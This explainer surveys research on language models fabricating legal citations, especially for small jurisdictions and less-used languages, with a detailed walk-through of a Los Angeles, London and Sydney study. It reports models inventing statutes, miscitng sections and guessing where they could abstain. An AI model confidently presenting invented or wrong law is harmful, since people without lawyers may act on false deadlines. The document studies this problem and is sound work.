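# Do AI models fabricate more law for small jurisdictions and less-used languages?

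## What counts as fabricated law, and what makes a legal system thinly documented

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes describe law that does not exist. They cite statutes that no parliament passed, attach a real section number to the wrong rule, or misstate what a real provision requires. Most researchers call this hallucination, though fabrication is a plainer word. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) traced more than 1,000 court filings that contained fabricated citations.

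Most early measurements covered American law in English. Models may well do worse on law that they had less text to learn from, such as the law of small countries, state and local law, new regulations, and laws in languages with little presence online. Testing this requires a definition of fabrication that stays the same across studies and a way to identify which legal systems have little text available.

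### One question, four answers

A tenant in Los Angeles moved out 45 days ago and still has no deposit back. How long may the landlord keep it? California law allows 21 days, and the rule stands in section 1950.5(h)(1) of the state's Civil Code. A chatbot might reply in any of these ways:

- "21 days, under Civil Code section 1950.5(h)(1)." This is correct.
- "21 days, under section 14 of the California Rental Deposits Act." There is no such Act. This is an *invented citation*, a reference to a statute, section or case that does not exist.
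- "21 days, under Civil Code section 1950.5(g)(1)." That paragraph exists but deals with something else. This is a *wrong citation*, a reference to a real source that does not support what the answer says.
- "60 days, under Civil Code section 1950.5(h)(1)." The address is right and the rule is false. This is *misstated content*, a false account of a correctly identified source.

The third reply is real. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) got it from one of the models they tested in *Place Matters* and marked it as a minor error, since the rule was right and the reference was off by one subsection. Wrong citations can be much further off. Asked about a defendant in Sydney who flees before his last court date, a model cited section 176(1) of a New South Wales sentencing statute for the court's power to order an arrest. That section is about offenders who want to challenge the information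 behind a decision to revoke their parole.

Some errors are borderline. Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law has 43 articles, so a citation of its Article 57 refers to a real law but a nonexistent article. This is an invented citation, although a checker who only asks whether the law exists would accept it. In *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) point out that "existence" has several levels of strictness and want every benchmark to state which one it applies.

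They also give an example of an error that a quick look-up would miss. Someone who has lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. The 30-day rule is real, current and on topic, but it doesn't apply here because the next paragraph gives 60 days whenever a federal agency is a party. An answer that cites the 30-day rule therefore contains a wrong citation, as does one that uses a rule from another country or from a version of the law that has since been amended.

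### Where a citation comes from

A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. What it learns about a law is stored in billions of numerical parameters, along with everything else it learns. It generates a citation as it would any other phrase, by assigning a probability to each possible continuation and producing a likely one, not by looking up the statute. If thousands of web pages mention section 1950.5 next to the word "deposit", that number will be by far the most likely. But when a provision appears only a handful of times in the training text, several numbers may be about equally likely. The model will usually produce one anyway, because it has learned from other laws what a citation should look like.

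The errors are consistent with this. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked three models which article of the Saudi law governs a given matter. On answerable questions, 40 percent of the wrong article numbers were within three of the right one, and the most common error was to be off by exactly one. The models also repeatedly miscited a few articles, such as Article 13, on the duty to inform people about the use of their data, which they wrongly cited 12 times. They did not have to guess, because every prompt allowed *abstention*, which means saying that one does not know or that no such provision exists.

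In a *closed-book* test, the model answers from memory, with no documents or search. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models this way, some proprietary and some open-weight (anyone can download and run those), to measure what each had learned about Colombian law. In a test with *retrieval*, a search finds legal texts and gives them to the model to use as it answers. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, tested models on Thai law both ways and, in a third condition, gave them exactly the sections that the court had relied on.

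The two ways of answering tend to produce different mistakes. A model that is given the statute is less likely to invent one, but it can still misread the text. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) follows a typology that Dahl and colleagues developed for American case law, and distinguishes between distorting a document the model was given and contradicting the actual law.

### The legal terms

A *jurisdiction* is a territory or body with its own law, such as Thailand, California or the European Union. Its legislature passes *statutes*, which often leave the details to *implementing regulations*, lower-level rules that a ministry or agency makes under the statute. For example, the regulations under the Saudi data law set the 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach. If someone asks which article of the Law sets that deadline, the correct answer is that none does.

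Federal countries have both national and regional laws. A worker in Sydney with a complaint about her employer will probably need the Fair Work Act 2009, a federal statute. If her complaint is about her landlord, she needs the Residential Tenancies Act 2010, which applies only in the state of New South Wales.

Legal systems also differ in how much authority a court decision has. In *common-law* systems, used in England and most of its former colonies, a higher court's decision is a *precedent* that later courts must follow, so the decisions are themselves law. *Civil-law* systems, such as those of Germany and Colombia, rest on codes, and a judgment mostly shows how one court read the code. *Generating Legal Commentaries from Case Databases via Retrieval, Clustering, and Generation* (2026) notes that in German legal theory an argument from the country's highest civil court carries no more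 weight than the same argument from a lower court or a scholar (the Federal Constitutional Court is an exception). When judgments aren't online, a common-law country is therefore missing part of its law from the online record, while a civil-law country may still have its rules there but little evidence of how they are applied.

### Why some law leaves little text

A jurisdiction is *thinly documented* if little text about its law was available to collect and models were probably trained on little such text. This is an inference, because outsiders cannot look up how much Colombian or Senegalese law was in a commercial model's training data. Curran and colleagues had no access to the training data of the models they tested either.

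Small jurisdictions are thinly documented partly because fewer people have fewer disputes and write fewer law-firm pages, news reports and forum posts about them. Curran and colleagues suggest this as a reason models might know California, with 39 million people, better than New South Wales, with 8 million. Language also matters, independently of population. Ovcharov (2026), in *Multi-Legal-Bench*, reports that Ukrainian makes up 0.5 percent of mC4, a large multilingual collection of web text, which is an eighteenth of the share of Russian. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) counts Bengali among the languages for which current models have little data, although it has well over 200 million speakers.

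A law's age also affects how much has been written about it. The Saudi data law dates from 2021 and changed substantially in 2023, while lawyers have been writing about the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) since before its adoption in 2016. Even an old law can have little written about its current version if it was recently amended. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that half of 156,650 Thai court decisions cite law that has changed since the decision, and that 55 percent of the Acts Thailand's parliament has passed since 2002 amend or repeal an earlier one. Older judgments and articles stay online, so the old wording may well appear more often than the current wording for years.

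Many countries' legal systems are thinly documented partly because their law is poorly published. mySociety's *The state of African Legal Information Institutes* describes many sub-Saharan countries where neither government nor parliament puts legislation online. Laws.Africa's *Open Access to African Legal Information* cites an index in which more than 90 percent of the African countries surveyed fail to provide the essentials of free access to statutes, judgments and official gazettes. When Laws.Africa (2020) began to digitise those gazettes, it found them easier to get from libraries in the former colonial powers than in Africa.

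Legal texts that reach the web may still be hard to use. *An Senegalese Legal Texts Structuration Using LLM-augmented Knowledge Graph* (2025) reports that many recent Senegalese documents exist only as scanned images, which software must first convert into text. The University of Oxford's Bodleian Libraries warn readers of African law that online collections tend to hold statutes as first enacted. A model that learned from such a collection could quote a statute's original text accurately but misstate the current law if the statute has since been amended.

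Rich countries have gaps too. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026) reports that only about 1 percent of German court decisions are published, and the legal scholar Hanjo Hamann puts the share at 0.25 percent in 1971 and 0.53 percent in 2017. *Challenges and Opportunities for Visual Analytics in Jurisprudence* (2024) attributes much of the difficulty with lower courts to data protection rules. Scholarly commentary, which explains each section of a code and often repeats its wording, is largely held in commercial databases. This matters because a statute book contains each rule only once, and a model's repeated chances to connect a subject with its section number would come mostly from other people's writing about the rule.

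Population is therefore a poor proxy for how well a legal system is documented. Ovcharov describes a corpus of 165 million court decisions from 20 jurisdictions, of which 134 million come from Ukraine because it has an open national registry. France, which has more people, supplies 0.72 million, and Lithuania supplies 51,000. Ukraine is thus rich in case law but poor in general web text, while Germany is large and wealthy but leaves most of its judgments unpublished. Bangladesh has more people than either, and models handle its legal language badly. Even when a corpus is public, a particular model may not have trained on it. These causes also often occur together. Saudi data protection law is recent, written in Arabic and partly hidden in regulations, so a high error rate on it could come from any of the three.

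### What a rate counts

A *fabrication rate* is a fraction that depends on what counts as a fabrication and what the count is divided by. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model answers 25 questions with four citations each, for a total of 100. Seventy are correct, one names a law that does not exist, three name a nonexistent section of a real law, 16 are wrong citations, and 10 misstate the content of the right source.

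| Errors counted | Share of the 100 citations | Share of the 25 answers with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Laws that do not exist | 1% | 4% (1 answer) |
| All invented citations | 4% | 12% (3 answers) |
| Invented and wrong citations | 20% | 48% (12 answers) |
| Invented, wrong and misstated | 30% | 64% (16 answers) |

The same output can yield a rate of 1 percent or 64 percent, depending on how errors are counted. The gap between the columns grows with the number of citations in an answer. If each citation independently has a probability *p* of being bad, an answer with *n* citations contains at least one bad one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 2 percent, that probability is 18 percent for ten citations and 45 percent for thirty. (Real errors tend to cluster in the same answers, which lowers the figure somewhat.) Liu and colleagues found that newer ChatGPT models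 put more citations into each document than older ones, so the share of documents with a fabrication can rise while the rate per citation stays the same.

Published studies show the same spread. Curran and colleagues checked 900 answers about Los Angeles, London and Sydney and found an error in 54 percent, a major error in 36 percent, and a law that did not exist in 0.5 percent. In *LexAgentHallu*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested legal agents, which are models that search and reason over several steps. In one set-up, Gemini 3.1 Pro made at least one substantive legal error in 88 percent of its runs, but on average it committed only 28 percent of the applicable error types in those same runs. Both figures also reflect a deliberately hard test, since six other models had failed the closed-ended questions on all four attempts.

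How a study counts non-answers can reverse a ranking. Curran and colleagues let models reply that no written law applied, and counted those replies as answers without a fabrication. Gemini 1.5 Pro then had a fabrication rate of 53 percent, slightly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 56 percent. But Gemini gave 75 of the 86 "no law" replies. When those replies are excluded, its rate rises to 71 percent, while Claude's hardly changes.

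Fabrication rates also depend on the mix of questions. Alrajeh's overall rates run from 20 to 26 percent, but they combine results for the GDPR and the Saudi law and include *false-premise questions*, which contain a mistake the model should reject (for example, that Article 20 of the GDPR governs breach notification, when it actually governs data portability). On direct questions about the Saudi law alone, the rates were 60 to 77 percent.

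Excluding citations that are hard to verify can hide errors in the least documented parts of a legal system. Akarajaradwong and colleagues count only invented citations, and they leave out references to ministerial regulations because their database cannot settle whether those exist. This avoids penalizing models for citations that may be real, but it also means the reported rate doesn't cover invented ministerial regulations.

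Comparisons between places are therefore safest within a single study, which uses one definition and one denominator throughout. Comparisons across studies can be badly misleading. Manrique and colleagues classed 1.6 percent of citations to Colombian law as non-existent, but the figure is 47 percent if wrong citations are also counted. Comparing only the 1.6 percent with the 54 percent for Los Angeles, London and Sydney would suggest that models know Colombian law far better than Californian or English law.

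## Four views on whether AI fails small legal systems

A model may make more mistakes about Saudi law than about European law because it has read too little about Saudi law or because it is weak in Arabic. It may also just be a weak model, or one that cannot search, in which case a better system would make far fewer mistakes. People concerned with access to justice say that perhaps AI should be compared with the help people would have without it, rather than across countries. Someone can hold several of these views at once, but they lead to different predictions and remedies.

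### Too little text about the law

Curran and colleagues suggest that models make more mistakes about a law when their training text mentions it less often. Their results from three cities fit this, with the fewest errors in Los Angeles and the most in Sydney, though the study was not designed to establish a cause. Alrajeh goes further and concludes that the obstacle is the statute, not the language, because the models tested were almost perfect on the GDPR but got most Saudi articles wrong in both English and Arabic.

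Most of the evidence for the mechanism comes from outside law. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, studied models whose training text is public, so they could count how often a fact appeared in it. ("Long-tail" knowledge means the many facts that each appear rarely.) For a question about Dante's birthplace, for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when ten documents linked the question to its answer, and more than 55 percent when 10,000 did.

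Two checks count against the idea that questions about rare facts are simply harder. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, once on a full collection of web text and once after deleting every document relevant to a sample of the questions (about 30 percent of the collection). The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, while both models did badly on questions that had always had few. This is good evidence that the number of relevant documents affects how well models answer, although the counts are rough. In a manual check, only about 60 percent of the counted documents contained relevant information.

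BLOOM is an old model, but in *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 37 of 38 newer ones. They asked each model for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change and 0.43 on rural dropout.

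Scholarly references are a fairly close analogue of legal citations, because both attach a more or less arbitrary label to a subject. The mistakes are similar too. Many models named a real paper but got the year or a co-author wrong, much as a legal answer might cite the right Act but the wrong section. The smallest models mostly filled in a template. Of nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B, eight cited the same 1971 book with different publication years. However, all the topics were in English. The study is also correlational, so it cannot show by itself that scarcity caused the errors.

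Tests of geographical knowledge show a similar pattern. *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) tested 20 models from 2023 on 11 World Bank statistics, such as population and unemployment, for about 200 countries. The average error was about 1.5 times as high for Sub-Saharan Africa as for North America, and all 20 models showed similar disparities. The World Bank publishes these figures for rich and poor countries alike, so the difference probably comes from how often other texts repeat them.

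Those models are long out of date, but newer ones still show the gap. On *TiEBe* (2025), a set of more than 23,000 questions about notable events in 23 regions, models recalled events better for wealthier countries. *ListQA* (2026) reports that models of every family and size are still worst on content about Africa and Asia. It also puts South America among the best regions, which doesn't fit a simple ranking by wealth or use of English. However, North America accounts for 78 percent of its questions, so the results for other continents rest on much smaller samples.

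### Why a model guesses at rare facts

There is also a mathematical argument that some fabrication follows from the way models learn. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved the first version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to cover users' questions and answers of "I don't know". The argument concerns *arbitrary facts*, such as birthdays, which, unlike sums, nobody can work out from other facts. Section numbers are largely arbitrary, since nothing about a tenant's deposit implies the number 1950.5.

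Pretraining, the first stage of training, tends to make a model *calibrated*, meaning its probabilities match how often things happen. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain, it rains on about 30 percent of those days. If such a model is asked about a fact missing from its training text, it will usually guess, as it does with rarely mentioned section numbers, and the guess will usually be wrong.

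A method devised by Alan Turing can estimate how often a question will concern a fact missing from the training text, based on the facts that did appear. Suppose a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen exactly once. The chance that her next sighting will be of a new species is then also about a fifth. By the same reasoning, the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how many more never appeared. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong right after pretraining.

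Two hypothetical statutes, the Harbour Act and the Orchard Act, have 100 sections each. Lawyers and journalists write about the Harbour Act all the time, but hardly anyone writes about the Orchard Act.

| In the training text | Harbour Act | Orchard Act |
|---|---|---|
| Sections that appear once | 5 | 60 |
| Sections that appear more often | 95, with 20 mentions each | 40, with 5 mentions each |
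| Total mentions | 1,905 | 260 |
| One-offs as a share of sections | 5% | 60% |
| One-offs as a share of mentions | 0.3% | 23% |

The birthday rule of thumb implies that a calibrated model would cite the wrong section for at least 5 percent of questions about the Harbour Act and 60 percent of questions about the Orchard Act. The theorem uses the lower figures in the last row because it assumes that people ask about each section as often as the training text mentions it. If they ask about obscure sections more often than that, the model will make more mistakes.

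Even the lower figures only illustrate the idea, since the theorem also subtracts several allowances. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *s* is the one-offs' share of mentions, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, *N* is the total number of mentions, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. For the Orchard Act alone, the third term exceeds 400 percent, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Nor is anything missing from an Act whose every section has appeared at least once.

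The bound becomes useful for a whole legal system. Suppose a country has thousands of statutes, the sections mentioned in the training text follow the Orchard Act's pattern, and many others never appear. If there are a million mentions in total and 99 possible wrong answers to each question, a perfectly calibrated model must get at least 23 − 2 − 12 = 9 percent of questions wrong. Another result in the same paper shows that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 24 percent. If the mentions followed the Harbour Act's pattern instead, that figure would be under 2 percent.

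*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports controlled simulations in which fabrication rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts that appeared once.

### What the bound assumes

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that questions resemble the training examples. Real training breaks all three, which generally makes errors more likely. Kalai and Vempala also assume that the world does not change, but legislatures keep amending the law. *Innovation* (2026) points out that their version also requires the facts missing from the training text to all be about equally likely to come up. Without this condition, one of the allowances grows with the size of the training text until the bound guarantees nothing.

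The assumption that facts are arbitrary matters most for legal questions. A model that has read many tenancy statutes can reasonably guess that a landlord must return a deposit within a few weeks, even in a country whose law it has never seen. It is much less likely to guess the section number. The bound therefore fits invented and wrong citations better than misstated content, although exact deadlines and fines can be arbitrary too. Even section numbers follow some patterns, since definitions tend to come early in a statute and penalties late.

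The bound also doesn't fully support the scarcity view. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about facts that appear more than once in the training data. Their example is references to published articles, which usually appear in several indexes and on the author's website. Models still invent such references, so there must be another cause, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may have too little capacity to store everything. Kandpal and colleagues' results also show that a few mentions are not enough, since BLOOM missed most questions that had ten relevant documents. Models could therefore get a statute wrong even if every section of it appeared more than once.

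### How abstention and search avoid it

A model can avoid the bound if it is not calibrated. A system that held a list of verified answers and said "I don't know" to every other question would never fabricate anything, though it would often be useless. Kalai and colleagues therefore describe hallucination as inevitable only for *base models*, which have been through only pretraining. Commercial chatbots go through further training, which can teach them to abstain.

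Kalai and colleagues argue that models often guess instead of admitting ignorance because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess can gain a point but never lose one. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. Abstaining is one way to trade calibration for accuracy, and giving some training examples extra weight is another. In Miao and Kearns's simulations, doing this for about 6 percent of the examples made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its fabrication rate.

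Search avoids the problem differently, by letting the model read a provision it never learned. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models three relevant-looking Wikipedia paragraphs with each question, accuracy improved most on the rare facts. But if the search finds nothing useful, the model must again either guess or decline to answer, and its training may still favour guessing. Someone who holds the scarcity view can therefore accept that the gap could be fixed by publishing more law in a form that models can learn from or search, and by training models to decline to answer when they find none.

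### The language barrier

A tenant in Bangkok will probably ask her question in Thai, about a statute written in Thai. A model that reads Thai poorly may misunderstand the question, the statute or both, even if it was trained on a lot of Thai law. Models also sometimes answer a question correctly in one language and incorrectly in another, so a model might learn a rule from an English commentary but fail to produce it when asked in Thai.

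Legal terms add to the difficulty because they belong to legal systems as well as to languages. English contract law generally enforces a promise only if the other side gives something in return, which lawyers call *consideration*. German law has no such requirement and no exact equivalent of the word. A Colombian whose constitutional rights are under threat can file an *acción de tutela*, a fast procedure that "injunction" translates only roughly. A model that relies mainly on English legal concepts could translate every word acceptably and still describe the wrong procedure.

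Researchers who favour the scarcity explanation have taken this possibility seriously. Curran and colleagues chose three English-speaking cities to limit confounding factors, and they expect larger differences in languages with less text. Alrajeh hypothesised that Arabic questions would produce worse answers, but the results did not support this.

Arabic may be too easy a test, since it has far more online text than most of the world's languages. The models in *TiEBe* performed about equally well in most of the languages tested, but much worse in Tok Pisin, widely spoken in Papua New Guinea, and Amharic, widely spoken in Ethiopia. This pattern fits a threshold better than a steady decline as the amount of text falls. Once a model has been trained on enough text to understand a language well, more may make little difference to its factual recall, but below that point nearly everything it does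 in the language suffers. Results for Arabic would then be a poor guide to how models handle legal questions in Amharic.

Legal benchmarks are also unevenly spread across languages, though English is no longer the only language with many. Akarajaradwong and colleagues audited 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. About 15 cover Chinese law, while Greece and Thailand have one each. Developers can hardly notice a model's weakness in a language that has no legal benchmark.

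When little text is available about a country's law, little is usually available in its language either, so a model's failure on an Amharic question about Ethiopian law could come from either shortage. When someone asks about the same law in English, the answer should improve if the language was the barrier and stay about as bad if the model never learned the law.

### Weak models and missing search

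Akarajaradwong and colleagues think fabrication depends mainly on the model and on whether it searches. Thai law is written in its own language and script, and little of the world's legal writing concerns it. Yet Claude Fable 5.1, answering from memory, cited 6,157 Thai sections without inventing any, while one small open-weight model invented more than half of those it cited. Scarcity alone cannot explain such a wide range, because the same Thai legal text is publicly available to every developer, although some may have collected more of it than others.

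Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that further training on Thai or legal text taught most of the models they compared little additional law. A search tool improved the scores of 27 out of 33 models, and the six that did worse with it either never used it, used it rarely or could not make use of what it found. They conclude that developers of Thai legal systems should prioritize tool use over both Thai data and legal data. On this view, the gap will narrow as models improve, even if no more is written about a small country's law, and anyone with access to a strong model that searches can already avoid much of the gap.

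Smith and colleagues' results lend this view some support, even though they also show the effect of scarcity. Their equation predicts the quality of a model's references from two numbers, its parameter count *P* and the number of published works on the topic *S*:

quality = σ(1.48 log<sub>10</sub> *P* + 0.46 log<sub>10</sub> *S* − 5.19)

Here *P* is in billions, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Making a model ten times larger adds 1.48 inside the brackets, the same as multiplying a topic's published works by more than a thousand. A larger model can therefore make up for a shortage of text. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the correlation between a topic's frequency and the quality of the references was close to zero across the 24 topics.

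The rarest topics are still a problem. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters, some 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro, to do as well on rural school dropout as DeepSeek V4 Pro did on climate change. How this evidence applies to a country's law depends on how rare a topic that law is. Thai law may be like the moderately rare topics that the best models have now mastered, while the by-laws of a small Pacific island may be more like rural school dropout.

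The gap may also persist for other reasons. A model that cites only real sections can still choose the wrong ones. Each new statute or amendment brings the problem back, at least for models that answer from memory. Many people also do not use the best models. Alrajeh tested free tiers and open-weight models because individuals, small firms and public bodies in the Gulf region mostly rely on them. If strong models cost more, the gap could shrink in tests while people in poorer countries notice little improvement.

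### The help people would otherwise have

The remaining view is that even if errors are more common in some countries, they should be compared with what people would do without a chatbot. Someone who is about to lose her home and cannot afford a lawyer has little reason to care whether the model would do better in Los Angeles. She might otherwise ask a neighbour, guess at the deadline or do nothing. A chatbot that is often wrong could still leave her better off. The case for using one is strongest where lawyers and legal aid are scarcest, which may well be where models are least accurate about the law.

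Curran and colleagues write that chatbots appeal to people because they are free or cheap, easy to use and able to respond to a person's circumstances. They cite evidence from Czechia, the United Kingdom and California that ordinary people increasingly turn to chatbots for legal information, including work by Margaret Hagan on standards for AI legal help. They also cite Dahl and colleagues, who studied fabrication in American case law and say that models must "actually know the law" if they are to help close the justice gap. Otherwise, Curran and colleagues warn, plausible but false information could do the most damage to the people who most need help.

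Whether imperfect help is better than none therefore depends on how often it is wrong and how much harm the errors do. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule for tests in which a correct answer earns one point, silence earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Under this rule, answering is better than silence only when the chance of being right is greater than *t*. If a false deadline does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, the model has to be right more than 75 percent of the time to do more good than harm. On Alrajeh's direct questions about Saudi law, the best model was right only 40 percent of the time.

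But silence may be the wrong baseline. If the woman facing eviction would otherwise act on a bad guess of her own, a less accurate model could still improve her chances. She might also check its answer at a court office, which would make an error less harmful. A confident false answer, though, might stop her from looking for help that exists. Error rates alone cannot show which happens more often. That would take evidence about what people do with the answers and how their cases turn out.

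The table sets out what each view predicts when one condition changes and the others stay the same.

| View | Another place | Another language for the question | A stronger model | Access to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | More errors where less text about the law exists | Little change if the law is the same | Fewer errors overall, but the rarest law remains the worst | A much smaller gap, if the law is online |
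| Language barrier | Little difference between places that share a language | More errors in languages with little text | A smaller gap if the model has improved in that language | Limited help if the model reads the language badly |
| Weak models and missing search | Large gaps for weak models, small ones for the best | Large gaps for weak models, small ones for the best | A much smaller gap | A much smaller gap, if the model uses the tool |
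| Help people would otherwise have | More benefit from the same accuracy where other help is scarce | More benefit where help in that language is scarce | More benefit if people without lawyers can afford it | More benefit if people without lawyers can use it |

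## The same legal problem put to a model in different places

If models fabricate more when they were trained on less text about a law, the same model should make more mistakes about some places than about others. Comparing its errors on two jurisdictions' statutes isn't a fair test, because statute books differ in size, subject and arrangement. Much of California's everyday law is in a few large codes, while England's is spread across many separate Acts. A hundred sections drawn at random from each would cover different subjects, so a gap in the scores might only mean that one set was harder. Many of the sections would also deal with things people rarely ask a chatbot about.

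### One problem, several laws

Comparative lawyers faced this difficulty long before language models. Their main answer is *functionalism*, which starts from a practical problem and compares how different legal systems solve it. For example, a tenant whose landlord won't return her deposit has much the same problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. A researcher can put her problem to a model three times, changing only the city, and check the law it cites each time. This works even if the laws are very different, as long as the problem arises in all three places.

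Curran and colleagues took 100 posts from r/legaladvice, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers for legal help. There were 25 each on housing, employment and family matters, and 25 on crime and traffic. They rewrote each post as a sentence or two of neutral facts plus a question, and removed words that gave away the country, such as "DMV", the American name for a vehicle licensing office. They then used a template to set the scenario in one of the three cities. Naming a city instead of a country meant that local rules could apply to a parking or planning problem.

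The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which powered the main consumer chatbots in late 2024. Each had to answer the question, cite a law down to the exact section, and summarize what that section provides. A hundred scenarios, three cities and three models make 900 answers. (For each one, Curran and colleagues took the most common of ten replies.)

Two qualified lawyers looked up the cited laws online and compared them with the summaries. They called a summary accurate if it was right in all essential respects. They called an error minor if most of the summary was right or the reference was slightly off, and major if the answer was worse. Both lawyers independently labelled 216 of the answers and reached a kappa of 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is respectable but leaves some doubt about individual labels.

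They tested for fabrication and did not grade the overall quality of the legal advice. They checked that each answer addressed the question and that the cited law appeared to support at least part of it, and confirmed this for all but 22 of the 900. A model could still summarize a real section accurately but overlook another law that changes the outcome.

### Los Angeles, London and Sydney

| 300 answers per city | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
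|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 138 | 105 | 88 |
| Minor error | 64 | 52 | 45 |
| Major error | 72 | 112 | 138 |
| "No written law applies" | 26 | 31 | 29 |
| **Answers with any fabrication** | **45%** | **55%** | **61%** |
| **Answers with a major one** | **24%** | **37%** | **46%** |

The whole difference comes from major errors. Minor errors were most common in Los Angeles, where a model more often gave roughly the right rule with a slightly wrong citation. The gap remains when the non-answers ("no written law") are excluded, with the overall rates rising to 50, 61 and 68 percent, in the same order.

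All three models did best in Los Angeles, but the ranking of London and Sydney varied by model. Claude did worse in Sydney, with a rate of 65 percent compared with 57 percent in London, whereas GPT-4o did slightly worse in London (58 percent) than in Sydney (55 percent). Gemini's rate was almost the same in London (49 percent) as in Los Angeles (48 percent). GPT-4o had the widest single gap, with 13 major errors about Los Angeles and 40 about London.

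Could differences of this size be luck? Curran and colleagues used a *chi-square test*, which compares the observed counts with those expected if the city made no difference. The models fabricated something in 136 answers about Los Angeles, 164 about London and 183 about Sydney, a total of 483. An even split would give each city 161 answers with a fabrication and 139 without. The observed counts differ from 161 by 25, 3 and 22, so

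χ² = (25² + 3² + 22²)/161 + (25² + 3² + 22²)/139 = 6.94 + 8.04 ≈ 15.0

With three cities, chance alone would produce a value above 6.0 one time in 20, and a value of 15.0 or more about one time in 1,800. For major errors the statistic is 32.1, and chance would produce a value at least that high about once in nine million tries.

Those odds overstate the evidence, because the test assumes that the 900 answers are independent. Each city's 300 answers come from only 100 problems, each put to three models, and when one model gets a problem wrong, the others often will too. If the three models always failed together, each city would have only 100 separate results, and the statistic would fall by two-thirds, to 5.0, which is below the usual threshold for statistical significance. The models were less alike than that, since all three named the same law only about 40 percent of the time and the same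 section 8 percent of the time.

The scenarios also repeat across the cities, which probably has the opposite effect. Comparing the three cities on the same question removes some of the noise from questions that are hard everywhere, but an ordinary chi-square test doesn't do this. A test that paired each scenario across the cities would have suited the design better.

Curran and colleagues also tested each model separately, which removes the overlap between models. For fabrications of any kind, only Claude's differences between cities pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, while those for GPT-4o and Gemini fall a little short. For major errors, the differences pass easily for all three models. The finding about major errors is therefore firmer, and it also matters more to someone who relies on the answer.

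### Is scarcity the reason?

The best evidence for scarcity as a cause comes from within Sydney. Apart from the Family Law Act, the models cited the federal Fair Work Act and New South Wales's Residential Tenancies Act far more often than any other Australian statute there. Fabrications appeared in 39 percent of the 33 answers that cited the Fair Work Act and in all 32 that cited the Residential Tenancies Act. Both are modern statutes in English, and the same models answered about them for the same city, so most of the usual differences between countries can't explain the gap.

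Answers to housing questions were the worst everywhere, so the subject explains part of this contrast. Comparing the four areas of law across the cities shows how much of it the subject does not explain.

| Answers with any fabrication (75 per cell) | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 43% | 48% | 41% |
| Family | 43% | 55% | 56% |
| Crime and traffic | 41% | 55% | 68% |
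| Housing | 55% | 61% | 79% |

Housing is 12 points worse than employment in Los Angeles and 13 points worse in London, but 37 points worse in Sydney. In Australia, employment and family law are mostly federal, while crime, traffic and housing are mostly state matters. Grouping the table's subjects this way gives Sydney a rate of 49 percent in the mostly federal subjects, compared with 43 percent in Los Angeles and 51 percent in London. In the mostly state subjects, Sydney's rate is 73 percent, compared with 48 percent in Los Angeles and 58 percent in London. The mostly state subjects therefore account for all of Sydney's disadvantage relative to London and most of it relative to Los Angeles.

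The scarcity view predicts this, since people across Australia write about the Fair Work Act, while mainly people in New South Wales write about its tenancy act. Another possible reason is that models mix up the New South Wales act with the Residential Tenancies Acts of Victoria, South Australia and Western Australia, which have the same name but different section numbers. The 32 failures also aren't independent evidence, because they come from three models and at most 25 housing scenarios, and a single confusion about how the Act is numbered could spoil many answers.

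London's result is harder to explain. London came out ten points behind, even though England has about 50% more people than California and so might be expected to have more legal text. England may still have less text about its law than California does.

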